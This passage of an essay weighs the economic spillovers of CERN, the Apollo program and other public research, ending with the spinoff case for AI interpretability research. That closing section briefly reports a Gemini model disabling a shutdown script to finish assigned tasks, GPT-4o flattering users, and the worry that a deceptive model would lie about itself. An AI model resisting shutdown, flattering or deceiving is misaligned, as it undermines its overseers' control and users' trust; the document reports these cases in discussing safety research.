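Sources also differ on the overall ratio. CERN Courier's *Can companies benefit from Big Science?* (2003) gives 3.7 for CERN and describes it as a return for the supplier. Bianchi-Streit (2004), a member of the 1984 team, gives a range of 3 to 3.5 for research organisations in *Technology Transfer and Technological Learning through CERN's procurement activity*. She also reports a less familiar figure from the 1984 survey, that the gains to suppliers equalled 60 percent of what CERN had cost. The ratio of 3.0 compares those gains with CERN's spending on high-technology contracts alone, while the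 60 percent compares them with its whole cost, including salaries and electricity. Even if all the extra sales were pure benefit, the suppliers' gains would not have covered CERN's cost.

### The European Space Agency's survey

Schmied and two colleagues, Patrick Cohendet and R. Larue de Tournemine, carried out a similar survey for the European Space Agency (ESA) in 1978. They found a ratio of 2.7 to 1, somewhat lower than CERN's.

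The Strasbourg researchers who studied ESA's contractors sorted the benefits into four kinds. Technological benefits came from new or improved products. Commercial benefits came from new customers, who were often impressed that a firm had worked for the agency. Organisational benefits came from better management and quality control. For the fourth kind, the researchers put a value on the workforce's skills, including teams of specialists that a firm could keep together because of ESA's contracts.

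The four kinds of benefit differ in how likely they are to be net gains for the economy. A better product can benefit everyone who buys it, but a customer who chooses a firm for its reputation may be leaving another supplier. The specialists in an ESA team could probably have found demanding work elsewhere.

Schmied worked on both of CERN's surveys and on ESA's, and all three relied on suppliers' own estimates, so the similarity of their results does little to confirm them. If managers generally overestimate how much they gained from a prestigious customer, all three ratios would be too high.

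### Were the sales new?

Webre's main objection was that the CERN team had assumed 100 percent additionality, meaning that none of the suppliers' extra sales were taken from other firms. He thought this assumption was extreme and that it was up to CERN to justify it. At the other extreme, suppliers might have taken all their extra sales from competitors, in which case CERN would have spent public money helping one group of firms against another.

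One of the team's two reasons for its assumption was that the markets were growing, so nobody was losing existing sales. Webre replied that a firm in a growing market expects to grow with it. If a CERN supplier takes half of that growth, its competitors are worse off than they would have been, even though their sales never fall.

The team also argued that CERN bought only the most advanced products, which forced competitors to improve. Webre found this overstated. Some of CERN's equipment was completely new or substantially improved, but not every piece led its field, and the technology was also advancing without CERN.

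The survey's own examples supported Webre. One firm used its CERN contracts to join a trade association, which brought it more work. Another sold CERN "standard, but specialized, hydraulic equipment" that became the industry standard. Customers benefit when they no longer have to compare competing standards, but firms that made the other kinds of equipment lost sales. Webre accepted that CERN had probably increased total sales of high-technology products, but he saw no evidence that the increase was close to three to one.

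The table shows how the result changes with additionality. The last column assumes that a tenth of each new sale is profit.

| Share of extra sales that is new | New sales per franc of contracts | New sales as a share of CERN's whole cost | Profit per franc of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 3.0 francs | 60 percent | 0.30 francs |
| 50 percent | 1.5 francs | 30 percent | 0.15 francs |
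| 20 percent | 0.6 francs | 12 percent | 0.06 francs |

As with NASA's spinoffs, profit is closer to social benefit than sales are, because most of the money from a sale covers costs. Profit leaves out the skills that engineers take to their next employer and what customers gain from better products, but these benefits would have to be very large for the total social benefit to equal sales.

CERN's supporters can reasonably reply that most of the extra sales were new, at least for Europe. The first survey found that about 33 percent of them replaced imports from outside Europe and another 30 percent were exports to the rest of the world. Webre agreed that these sales were entirely new from a strictly European point of view. Even if suppliers took all of their remaining sales from other European firms, 63 percent of the total would still be new, or about 1.9 francs for every franc of contracts.

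That is probably too generous, since some of the exports could have replaced those of another European company. The reply also works only for a government that doesn't mind American and Japanese firms losing the business. Webre doubted that it would help the case for the Super Collider. American companies already led the most advanced parts of the computer market, and small firms in Ohio needed less help to sell in Texas than small firms in Belgium did to sell in Italy.

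### Checking company accounts

Company accounts avoid some of these problems because they record sales and profits rather than opinions about CERN. Paolo Castelnovo, Massimo Florio and colleagues (2018) used accounts to study suppliers to the Large Hadron Collider. CERN gave the researchers its records of orders between 1995 and 2008. In total, 1,360 suppliers in 35 countries had at least one order of more than 10,000 francs, although European firms received over 99 percent of the money. The researchers graded each order by how advanced it was, from off-the-shelf products to equipment that a firm had to develop jointly with CERN.

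They found usable accounts for about 350 of the firms, covering 1991 to 2014, and compared each firm's results before and after its first order. They tested whether a CERN order led a firm to do more research, whether that research led to patents, whether the patents made the firm more productive, and whether higher productivity raised its profits. They found statistically significant links along this chain. Suppliers of advanced technology accounted for most of the effect, as one would expect if firms were learning from difficult work.

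Comparing a firm before and after a CERN order can mislead if CERN tends to choose firms that are already improving. A company that has just hired good engineers, for example, is more likely both to win a difficult contract and to file patents over the next few years. The analysis also left out about three-quarters of the suppliers for lack of data, and they may have done worse than those it included.

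Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities*, added a comparison group by matching 815 firms that received their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024 with firms that had never supplied the laboratory. The matched firms were in the same country and narrow industry, were the same type of company, and had been about the same size in the year before the order.

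The suppliers did better on every measure. Within five years of the first order, their turnover was 14 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, their workforce 13 percent larger and their tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, 27 percent larger. Their stock of patents was 15 percent larger, and their intangible assets, which include the value of research and software, 63 percent larger. Intangible assets rose within a year, but patents took about four years to increase. An earlier analysis of Large Hadron Collider suppliers found a longer delay of five to eight years before patents appeared.

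This is the best evidence so far that CERN contracts benefit the firms that get them. CSIL, which worked on the study, had found no significant effect on the sales of ITER's contractors, but it followed those firms for only two years. The matching still leaves some doubt, because firms of the same size in the same industry can have very different prospects, and CERN has good reason to pick the better ones. Turnover also includes what CERN itself paid the firms.

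The results are less informative about the economy as a whole. Turnover rose by 14 percent and employment by 13 percent, so sales per worker hardly changed. The average supplier grew but, by this crude measure, did not become noticeably more productive, and its extra workers may have come from other employers.

Comparing suppliers with similar firms can make displacement look like growth. Suppose two companies each sell €100 million of equipment a year. One wins a CERN contract, and its new reputation helps it take €6.5 million of business from the other. Their sales are now €106.5 million and €93.5 million, a gap of 14 percent, but total sales have not changed. This example is extreme because real suppliers will have taken few of their customers from the matched firms. Still, the study cannot show how much of the 14 percent reflected growth in total sales.

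In a 2024 survey of 502 CERN suppliers, about 72 percent reported better technical expertise, and 48 percent said they had developed new products. These kinds of benefit are the most likely to spread. But 54 percent had also entered new markets, and Rosemberg and colleagues found that this came mainly from the prestige of working with CERN, which suppliers called a "powerful reference". Webre had made the same point about the trade association almost forty years earlier. Most of a reference's value to one firm is a loss to another, though it can still benefit the economy if it helps customers find the best supplier.

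Much of CERN's spending also goes on work from which suppliers learn little. Between 1999 and 2024 it placed orders worth 14 billion francs, and a significant share paid for running the site, including heating and temporary staff, so it would be wrong to apply a ratio for high-technology contracts to the full amount.

Rosemberg and colleagues also report an input-output model by the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, in which CERN's purchases generate about 680 million francs of value added a year. CERN's orders averaged 543 million francs a year. Like Battelle's figure for genomics, the value-added figure measures the effect of spending, regardless of what the research achieves.

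### A cost-benefit analysis of the Large Hadron Collider

Suppliers are only one of the groups that gain from a collider. Florio, the physicist Stefano Forte and the economist Emanuela Sirtori (2016) tried to add up the benefits to everyone and compare them with the cost. Their calculation ran from 1993, when planning was under way, to 2025, when they expected the machine to close. In simplified form, it was:

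*net value = benefits to users − costs + value to people who never use it*

Users in this calculation include students, suppliers, scientists and visitors. The last term in the calculation covers taxpayers who don't use CERN and are simply glad that someone is discovering how the universe works. The economists set the value of any future practical use of the discoveries to zero because they thought nobody could estimate it, not because they claimed the Higgs boson would never be useful.

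The table gives their central estimates in billions of euros, discounted at 3 percent a year.

| Benefit | How they valued it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Higher pay over the careers of students and young researchers | 5.5 |
| Technology | Extra profits of suppliers, and money saved by outside users of CERN's free software | 5.3 |
| Value to non-users | What people said they would pay for the research | 3.2 |
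| Culture | Mainly visitors' travel costs and the time people spent on exhibitions, websites and news | 2.1 |
| Publications | The cost of producing later papers that built on the collider's results | 0.3 |
| Total benefits | | 16.4 |
| Total costs | | 13.5 |

Benefits exceed costs by €2.9 billion, a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.2. This is far below Battelle's 141, largely because Florio and his colleagues tried to measure benefits rather than spending.

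Many of the inputs were uncertain, so the economists gave each a range of possible values. A computer then picked values at random from these ranges and repeated the calculation thousands of times. Benefits exceeded costs in about 90 percent of the runs. The runs allow for errors in the inputs, but an error in the method would affect every run, so the result does not quite mean that there is a 90 percent chance that the collider was worth its cost.

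Training and technology together make up about two-thirds of the benefits. Lowering both estimates by 27 percent would eliminate the net gain. Halving the value of training alone would reduce the net gain to €150 million.

The training estimate relies on the idea that time at the collider raises a person's pay for the rest of their career. This is plausible, since physicists learn programming and statistics that banks and software companies want. But the people who get places at CERN are unusually able and would probably have earned high salaries anyway, so their pay should be compared with what they would have earned after equally demanding training elsewhere. Part of the higher pay may also reflect CERN's reputation, which helps one applicant get a job that would otherwise have gone to another.

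To estimate the benefit to suppliers, the economists used a ratio from the old CERN and ESA surveys of about three francs of extra sales for each franc of advanced orders, and counted only the profit on those sales. This deals with one problem with the surveys but not with additionality. If suppliers took half of those sales from competitors, about half of the profit is not a gain to society.

Software is similarly hard to value, because its worth to users depends on what else is available. CERN gives away programs that physicists wrote to analyse collisions and simulate particles, and hospitals, space agencies and banks use them. Rosemberg and colleagues give a more recent example, Indico, a free CERN program for organising conferences. In a survey of 2,100 people, users were willing to pay an average of €568 per event, and CERN's own copy has handled more than a million events, which would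 make it worth over €568 million. But without Indico, organisers would mostly have used another program, so the gain is only how much more Indico is worth to them than that program.

The value to non-users is the most unusual part of the calculation. Without it, benefits would come to €13.2 billion, slightly less than the costs. The economists estimated it by asking university students in several European countries what they would pay for the research, and applying the answers to taxpayers with a similar education. People often overstate what they would pay, especially for something admirable, and students may be keener on physics than most taxpayers. On the other hand, the economists counted no benefit to less educated taxpayers, although some of them must value the discoveries too.

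This at least puts a price on the mission, which supporters of big science often treat as beyond measurement. The economists dealt less satisfactorily with the scientists' own papers. They assumed the papers were worth exactly what they cost in scientists' time, and left both the cost and the value out of the totals. That valuation will seem much too low to a physicist who thinks the discovery of the Higgs boson was worth far more than the salaries behind it, and too high to a critic who thinks the same people could have done more useful research elsewhere.

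That critic's objection applies to the whole analysis. A ratio above one means that the collider was a better use of the money than investing it at 3 percent a year, but not that it was better than the best other research Europe could have funded.

### The Future Circular Collider

CERN now wants to build a much larger machine, the Future Circular Collider, and its member states will have to make that comparison. The collider would occupy a 91-kilometre circular tunnel under France and Switzerland, more than three times as long as the present one. It would first collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles, to measure the Higgs boson precisely. Later in the century, CERN could put a proton collider in the same tunnel. The electron machine alone would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs, or about $19 billion, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions*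 (2026).

The collider's supporters put the physics first, but they also promise practical benefits. CERN's *Think Big* (2026), a brochure for the public, calls the collider "an engine of knowledge and innovation" that will strengthen European competitiveness. In its announcement of the new European strategy for particle physics, CERN (2026) said that the machine would drive new technologies and train thousands of young scientists, engineers and technicians. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reports that Mark Thomson, CERN's director-general, made an economic case to the Financial Times in October. He cited the World Wide Web and the prospect of better high-temperature superconductors, which could help in power supply and medical equipment.

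Superconductors are a weaker example than they seem, because the strongest magnets would be for the proton collider, which is expected no earlier than the mid-2070s, according to Physics World's *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky*. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a benefit of €1 billion in 2075 is worth about €235 million today. Fusion companies are already paying to develop magnets from the same kind of material, so the technology may not need a collider.

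The supplier studies suggest a rough limit on what contractors might gain. Digging the tunnel accounts for slightly more than a third of the collider's cost, and tunnelling firms are unlikely to learn much they can use elsewhere. Suppose CERN spends the other 10 billion francs entirely on advanced equipment, each franc leads to three francs of other sales, half of those sales are new, and a tenth of the new sales is profit. Suppliers would then gain about 1.5 billion francs, or a tenth of the collider's cost. Training, software and benefits to the suppliers' customers would add to this. The physics would still have to justify a large part of the cost.

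Some physicists doubt the scientific case for a larger collider. Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theorist who has criticised the project since 2019, argues that there is no good reason to expect it to find new particles, and that the money would do more for physics in other areas. When physicists planned the Large Hadron Collider, they had strong grounds for thinking it would either find the Higgs boson or show that their theory was wrong. The new machine has no similar target. Its defenders answer that precise measurements of the Higgs boson are valuable whatever they show, and could reveal flaws in current theory that lead to new particles. That is a reasonable case for the experiment, but it makes the mission value harder to estimate.

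Other critics worry more about money and politics. In 2024 Germany, CERN's largest contributor, said that CERN's flagship project "has to be considered as not affordable", according to Research Professional News' *Cern can't brush off German objections to flagship project* (2024). Physics World calls for a backup plan because worsening relations between countries could make a project this large hard to fund and build.

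The project could also leave less money and fewer staff for the rest of CERN's work. Canelli (2026), Switzerland's scientific delegate to CERN's Council, recalls in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* that the laboratory reduced its permanent staff by about 800 to help pay for the Large Hadron Collider. Canelli presents this as proof of commitment, but it was also part of the opportunity cost, because those people could have worked on other experiments.

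The Council, which represents the member states, unanimously adopted the new strategy on 22 May 2026. It made the electron machine its preferred next project but did not decide to build it. In *The 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026), the Council describes the strategy as a scientific vision and asks CERN's management to look for money so that the Council can decide by 2028. If the full version proves too expensive, the second choice is a reduced one with two experiments instead of four, which would save about 15 percent.

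CERN still needs several billion francs beyond its normal budget to build the Future Circular Collider. Banks (2026), in *CERN accepts $1bn in private cash towards Future Circular Collider*, reports that private donors have pledged $1 billion, the first such gifts to a major CERN project in the laboratory's 72-year history. The pledges would cover about a twentieth of the collider's cost. Many member states are spending more on defence and may have little to spare, so CERN hopes for help from the European Union, the United States, Japan and China. China's particle physicists have offered to seek their government's support for joining, but if CERN has not approved the collider by 2029, they plan to try again to build their own.

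Germany remained hesitant in October 2026. If the Council approves the collider, construction would start in the early 2030s and the first data would arrive in the mid to late 2040s.

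## Natural experiments on the space race and other public research

CERN may have picked suppliers that were about to grow anyway, and NASA's contracts raise the same problem. Much of the money went to places such as Los Angeles and Long Island, where aircraft companies were already strong, so faster growth there in the 1960s might not have been NASA's doing.

The ideal test would have been for NASA to award its contracts by lottery. The winners and losers would then have been alike on average, and any later difference between them would have come from the contracts. A lottery is impractical for a Moon program, so economists look for natural experiments, in which an outside event divides similar people, firms or places much as a lottery would. Heidi Williams used one when she compared genes that the public Human Genome Project had sequenced in different years.

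Kantor and Whalley found a natural experiment for studying the space race. Their article came out in the *American Economic Review* in September 2025, two years after a working paper with the same title.

### Soviet plans and American factories

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 suddenly made some kinds of expertise valuable. A county whose electronics firms had already patented technology useful in space could expect business from NASA, whether or not those firms would otherwise have done well.

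Deciding which expertise counted as relevant to space was harder. NASA was in a hurry and bought whatever promising technology American companies already had, so its choices partly reflected which companies were doing well. Kantor and Whalley instead used Soviet choices, as described in declassified CIA assessments of the Soviet space program. The assessments show what one country needed to get into space, and Soviet engineers had no reason to prefer technologies in which Americans happened to lead.

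The two economists compared the scientific terms in these assessments with the text of American patents from before 1958. The closest matches included patents for pop-up fins and orbital devices. They then scored each industry in each county by how closely its patents resembled the Soviet technologies, and counted those above the median as suited to space work. Their data, from the government's census of factories, cover 19 manufacturing industries in 86 urban counties between 1947 and 1992. Electronics and transportation equipment, which includes aircraft, received 89 percent of NASA's contract money, so the economists treated these two as the space industries.

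As a simplified example of the calculation, suppose that after 1958 the output of the space industries grew by 80 percent in suited places and by 30 percent in others, a gap of 50 percentage points. Some of that gap might come from a general boom in the suited places. If other industries there also grew 10 points faster than elsewhere, subtracting those 10 points leaves 40 that the space race could explain.

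The comparison is fair only if the places suited to space work weren't already pulling ahead of the others. The gap hardly changed between 1947 and 1958, which suggests they weren't. The comparison could still mislead if something else favoured the same places after 1958, such as military spending or the spread of computers. Kantor and Whalley got nearly the same results after adjusting for military patents and spending, research scientists and IBM mainframes, although the records of military patents are incomplete. A boom that these adjustments missed would probably make NASA look more successful than it was.

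### Bigger factories, but no more productive

The space industries grew much faster where they were suited to the work. The table gives the working paper's main estimates of the extra growth, converted to percentages.

| Outcome | During the space race (1959–1972) | Afterwards (1973–1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | +42% | +46% |
| Employment | +52% | +43% |
| Capital | +36% | +75% |
| Productivity | −4% | −2% |

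Productivity again means output relative to labour and capital. The two negative figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the space race years, the margin of error is about six points either way, so a productivity gain of more than about 2 percent is unlikely. This result, based on 6,759 observations, is more informative than the failure to find an effect in the 1970s models.

Their productivity measure relies on what factories were paid, which is a weakness because NASA paid many of its contractors their costs plus a fee. A company on such a contract that learned to build a guidance system with half the labour would also have received less money for it, and might have looked no more productive.

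That problem matters less for firms that weren't working for NASA, where spillovers should appear. Kantor and Whalley found no sign that other industries in the same counties grew faster or that neighbouring counties gained. The effects also weren't much larger by the late 1980s, as they should have been if companies had needed years to learn how to use space technology.

The main finding is that the space race enlarged the space industries in the places that got the work, but did not make those industries or their neighbours detectably more productive. The published article calls the overall economic effects "only modest", whereas the working paper called them "meaningful".

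Inventors moved to where the money was spent. If one county's space score was 10 percent higher than another's, the odds that an inventor in a space industry would move there rather than stay rose by about 3 percent during the space race and 7 percent afterwards. In Houston, an extreme case, only a tenth of the 6,000 scientists, engineers and administrators came from the area when NASA opened its Manned Spacecraft Center.

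Such moves could mean that one county gained at another's expense. To check, Kantor and Whalley added a measure of space activity in the places each county traded with. Adding it made almost no difference, which suggests that extra orders or new ideas roughly offset any harm from losing workers. They concluded that the national gains to the space industries were about as large as the local figures implied.

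### From 1.6 to 0.3

The working paper's multiplier of about 1.6 was close to estimates for other kinds of government spending, so NASA spending looked about average. In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the published article, Whalley gave a figure of about 0.3, or 30 cents of extra output per dollar. Florida State University, where Kantor teaches, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general, which makes NASA spending look below average.

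Neither the interview nor the university's announcement explains the change. Kantor told the interviewer that the estimated growth of the space industries was roughly 35 to 50 percent, close to the working paper's results. The revision therefore probably came from how the two economists converted that growth into dollars and compared it with NASA's spending.

A change in how output was measured may partly explain why the estimate fell from 1.6 to 0.3. The working paper describes the 1.6 as a gain in value added, but its calculation first scales value added up to total sales, which include the materials that factories bought from other firms. Total sales in American manufacturing at the time were a little more than twice value added, so leaving out that step would reduce 1.6 to about 0.75. Something else must also have changed to bring the estimate down to 0.3.

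A multiplier as low as 0.3 suggests that NASA's orders partly replaced other work. A company that sells NASA a dollar's worth of equipment has a dollar more in sales, but some of that dollar goes to suppliers in other places, and engineers who are building a spacecraft can't design airliners at the same time.

The lower multiplier also undermines the working paper's estimate that NASA's contracts returned 77 percent a year to society. If a dollar of spending adds only 30 cents of output, and the effect is not much larger decades later, the extra output never covers the cost. The program's mission would then have to provide most of its justification. Whalley said as much in the interview, suggesting that people judge such a program by how much they value sending someone to the Moon and bringing them back.

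### Spinoffs the comparison would miss

Kantor and Whalley regard their estimates as a lower bound on NASA's spillovers because they studied only manufacturing, and only the money that went to NASA's main contractors. This leaves out the agency's own research centres and the universities it paid, which may have done more basic research. Universities accounted for only 1.7 percent of NASA's total workforce in 1965, but one of them, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed the Apollo guidance computer.

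Even within manufacturing, comparing places can reveal only benefits that differ between them. If Apollo made chips cheaper for every electronics company in the country, companies in suited and unsuited counties would gain equally, and the gap between them would stay the same. The same is true of anything NASA published, such as its 1972 report on nitinol, which an engineer could read as easily in Iowa as in Los Angeles. The study therefore can't show how much Apollo sped up the development of the integrated circuit.

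The working paper includes a second test that could detect some of these wider benefits. It compares the space industries with other industries across the country, before and after 1958. Again, the space industries grew but did not become more productive. This is weaker evidence because anything else that happened to electronics or aircraft after 1958 would affect the result. The test would also miss benefits to the people who used the products, such as banks that bought better computers.

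Leaving out banks, hospitals and other services may matter less than it seems. *Heterogeneous Effects of Public R&D Spillovers and Structural Change*, a working paper on American firms from 1950 to 2020, reports that a 1 percent increase in spillovers from public research raised value added per worker by 1.51 percent in manufacturing but only 0.33 percent in services. These are averages for all public research, though, and NASA may be unusual because satellites are used mainly for services such as communications and weather forecasting.

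Benefits abroad could be a larger omission. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) examined changes in American research budgets that had little to do with economic conditions and tracked productivity in 69 other countries from 1980 to 2019. A budget increase equal to 1 percent of the accumulated value of federal research raised foreign productivity by about 1 percent after 12 years. Countries outside the original group of rich economies gained most. The researchers calculated that the United States kept at most about half of the total benefit from civilian research.

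The result suggests that counting only American benefits can seriously understate what public research is worth to the world, although a member of Congress might not count the half that goes abroad. It doesn't show that Apollo helped foreign economies, because the data start eight years after the last Moon landing and include NASA as only one of five agencies.

### Public research that did spread

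Researchers using similar methods have found clear spillovers from other American programs. One study covered the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which consists mostly of institutes for particular diseases or parts of the body. Panels of scientists score grant applications by scientific field, and each institute then funds its highest-ranked applications until the money runs out. An application can therefore succeed at one institute with a score that would have failed at another.

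Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these accidents to compare research areas that got slightly more money with similar areas that got slightly less. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, which makes them spinoffs in a fairly strict sense.

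Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some states add their own money when a local firm wins one. Technologies with more winners in those states therefore received more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. For every patent by a grant-winning firm, other inventors produced about three more, many of them in quite different technologies.

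Kantor and Whalley cite this study as finding a return to society of about 100 to 300 percent. They also note that just under half of the spillovers it measured were local. If Apollo's spillovers were similar, a study of local effects would have missed more than half of them but should still have found the rest.

The closest historical parallel to Apollo is the research the American government funded during the Second World War. The Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities for work on radar, weapons and medicine. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, compared places and technologies that received much of this work with those that received little. After the war, the places that had received more produced more patents in those technologies, and they stayed ahead until at least the 1970s. They also gained more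 high-technology companies and jobs.

The government wanted the best researchers quickly, as NASA did later, so it didn't award wartime contracts at random. The study's conclusions therefore depend heavily on the places it compares having followed similar paths before the war. Still, its results count against the view that an urgent government mission can't produce lasting spillovers.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied defence research in 26 industries in developed countries. Military budgets rise and fall with wars and changes of government, and these swings affect the aerospace industry far more than the textile industry. They used the swings to estimate how companies' own research spending changed when their industry received more public research money for military reasons. A 10 percent increase in public funding led companies to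 spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money. If companies and the government had been competing for a fixed number of engineers, companies would have cut their own research.

The effect also crossed borders. When the United States spent more on research in its chemical industry, for example, German chemical companies did more research too.

The extra research raised productivity only slightly, however. American defence research rose by a third between 2001 and 2004, after the September 11 attacks. Moretti and colleagues estimated that this raised annual productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points. In an economy of ten trillion dollars, each year of this faster growth adds about $500 million to output. The researchers' data on individual French firms were too imprecise to confirm the effect on productivity.

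### Why Apollo might have been different

Kantor thinks the type of research explains Apollo's weak spillovers. In the interview, he described the Moon program as an engineering feat that "cobbled together ideas that were already existing", and said that basic science might be expected to spread more. Robbins and colleagues had similarly found in 1972 that most of NASA's contributions were incremental. But Kantor and Whalley didn't compare basic with applied research, so they didn't test this explanation, and the other programs don't fit it very well.

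| Program | Type of research | Who did most of it | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo contracts | Applied | Large companies | Output and productivity |
| NIH grants | Much of it basic | Universities and hospitals | Companies' patents |
| Energy Department grants | Applied | Small companies | Patents |
| Wartime contracts | Applied | Companies and universities | Patents, start-ups and jobs |
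| Defence research | Mostly applied | Companies | Private research spending and productivity |

Only the NIH did much basic research, yet all four of the other programs had spillovers. The benefits of applied research can evidently spread, so Apollo's practical aims alone do not explain why its benefits failed to spread.

The best direct evidence on whether the type of research matters comes from De Souza and colleagues, who applied the same method to civilian and military spending. Civilian research raised foreign productivity by 0.6 percent at its peak, compared with 0.4 percent for military research, and the gain from civilian research lasted much longer. They suggest this is because civilian research is more basic and less of it is secret. Because these differences usually go together, the comparison can't show which one matters. Neither difference clearly separates Apollo from the wartime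 program, which was applied and much more secretive.

Distance from industry doesn't explain the difference either, because NASA gave most of its money to industrial companies, which should have been well placed to put new ideas into products. The money may also have gone to too few of them. Ten contractors received nearly 70 percent of NASA's contract spending in 1965, and a large aerospace company may keep what it learns to itself. The small firms that received energy grants may have had more contact with outsiders. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it, and a few large companies also dominate defence research.

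A more promising explanation is how many other people could use the results. Radar research helped develop electronics that airlines, shipping companies and broadcasters wanted, and a discovery about how cells grow may be relevant to several diseases. Demand was much lower for a Moon-landing apparatus, the subject of one of the NASA patents that Kantor and Whalley reproduce. The high share of NIH patents for unintended diseases shows that breadth can matter within medical research. But none of these five studies measured breadth in a way that allows comparison between programs, and Apollo also worked on chips and digital communications, which had very broad uses.

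The history of the space industry gives some support to the view that space technology spread once there were buyers for it. Gaetani and Whalley (2026), in *Old Space, New Space*, used patents to measure innovation in space technology and found that the largest surge came in the 1990s, when new markets were opening up, not during the race to the Moon. Cornet, Chavy-Macdonald and Foray, in *Defining Innovatisation*, similarly distinguish an era in which governments pursued technical feats for prestige from a later one in which companies had to please customers. Neither account is a natural experiment, and better computers and materials could also have contributed to the later surge.

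The contrast may also come partly from what the economists chose to measure. Three of the studies relied heavily on patents, while Kantor and Whalley looked for higher productivity, which is a much harder test because a company can patent an idea that never earns any money. In Kantor and Whalley's data, NASA's patents did increase, by nearly twice as much after the space race as during it. Moretti and colleagues are the only others in the table who measured productivity, and the gain they found was so small that a study like Kantor and Whalley's could easily have missed it. Apollo may therefore be less unusual than the headline results suggest. To find out, someone would have to count patents by companies that learned from NASA's contractors, as Myers and Lanahan did for energy.

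Studies of American public research as a whole find large productivity gains. According to ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025), Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated that federal civilian research returned between 140 and 210 percent to society. That average covers several agencies, including NASA, and is weak evidence about any one of them. But if the estimate is roughly right, the spinoff case for another Apollo is harder to make, because a government that mainly wanted higher productivity could spend the money on ordinary civilian research instead.

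## The spinoff defence of long-horizon AI interpretability

NASA's supporters advertised spinoffs for decades, but supporters of ambitious interpretability seldom mention them. Most justify the program by its goal of explaining neural networks completely. Anyone assessing the spinoff defence has to piece it together from remarks researchers made for other purposes and from the record of three tools: probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders.

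### What the advocates argue

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that many of AI's risks come from people not understanding the systems they build. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is unreliable, because a deceptive model could lie. Amodei wants something like a medical scan, which would show whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power and where its safeguards are weak. He was willing to bet that researchers would have one within five to ten years. He added that partial progress helps too, since every advance makes problems easier to diagnose. The value of a partial scan is mission value rather than spinoff, because it provides some of what the program set out to produce.

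Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, also justifies the research by its goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares current methods to hunting for a software bug by making the program print messages as it runs, which gives small clues that can mislead. Full understanding would be like a debugger, which lets a programmer stop the program and look at everything inside it. Gao also expects real understanding to stay useful as AI changes, whereas a fix that works for unknown reasons can fail without warning.

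Gao can point to some progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than 1,500 channels, the small pathways that carry information between words. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, the team did this in models specially trained to be easier to explain, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of. He admits full understanding may be impossible.

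David Bau, who leads an academic interpretability laboratory, defends interpretability research for its own sake in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He recalls that Venetian glassmakers were selling spectacles around 1600, and that Galileo ground the same glass into lenses for a telescope. The Venetian senate doubled Galileo's salary because the instrument could spot distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau wants his colleagues to ask what thinking is in the same spirit. His example reverses the usual spinoff argument, because the scientific discovery was a by-product of a practical trade.

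Christopher Potts of Stanford University comes closest to a spinoff argument in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), where he answers the complaint that the field has not improved AI. He lists several advances that he traces to interpretability, including better image classifiers and new designs for language models, and says that "one could create a very long list". He also reminds discouraged colleagues that people thought number theory was irrelevant until modern encryption was developed.

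Potts thinks that the gains in AI safety so far came mostly from testing how models behave and adjusting their training, rather than from interpretability. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its answers, and as far as the public knows, the company fixed it without studying the network's internals. His best examples of spinoffs are therefore improvements in what AI can do, which is awkward because many people support interpretability out of worry about powerful AI.

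### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, used to share the ambitious goal of completely reverse-engineering models. In July 2025 Nanda gave an interview to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who wrote in his summary that identifying 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people muddle through. That December the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. Its members were disappointed with the progress, but they thought that "pragmatically useful tools have come out of it", which is a concession to the spinoff defence.

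The team now starts with a long-term safety problem, finds a related task that it can test on current models, and tries the simplest method first. For example, Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and traced the behaviour to its instructions, which also told it to finish a set of maths problems and didn't make clear which task came first. Once they specified that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

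The team wants research to produce useful results within about ten years and especially values work that does so sooner. Another safety researcher objected, in a comment on the announcement, that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to predict what their theories would be good for. Richard Nelson made the same point about inventions. The team accepts that this objection might be true and wants part of the field to keep following its curiosity. It argues only that such work already attracts more researchers than it should, so the next person to join would do more good elsewhere. The team is right to compare what an additional researcher could achieve in each area, but it admits that it can't easily tell how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is.

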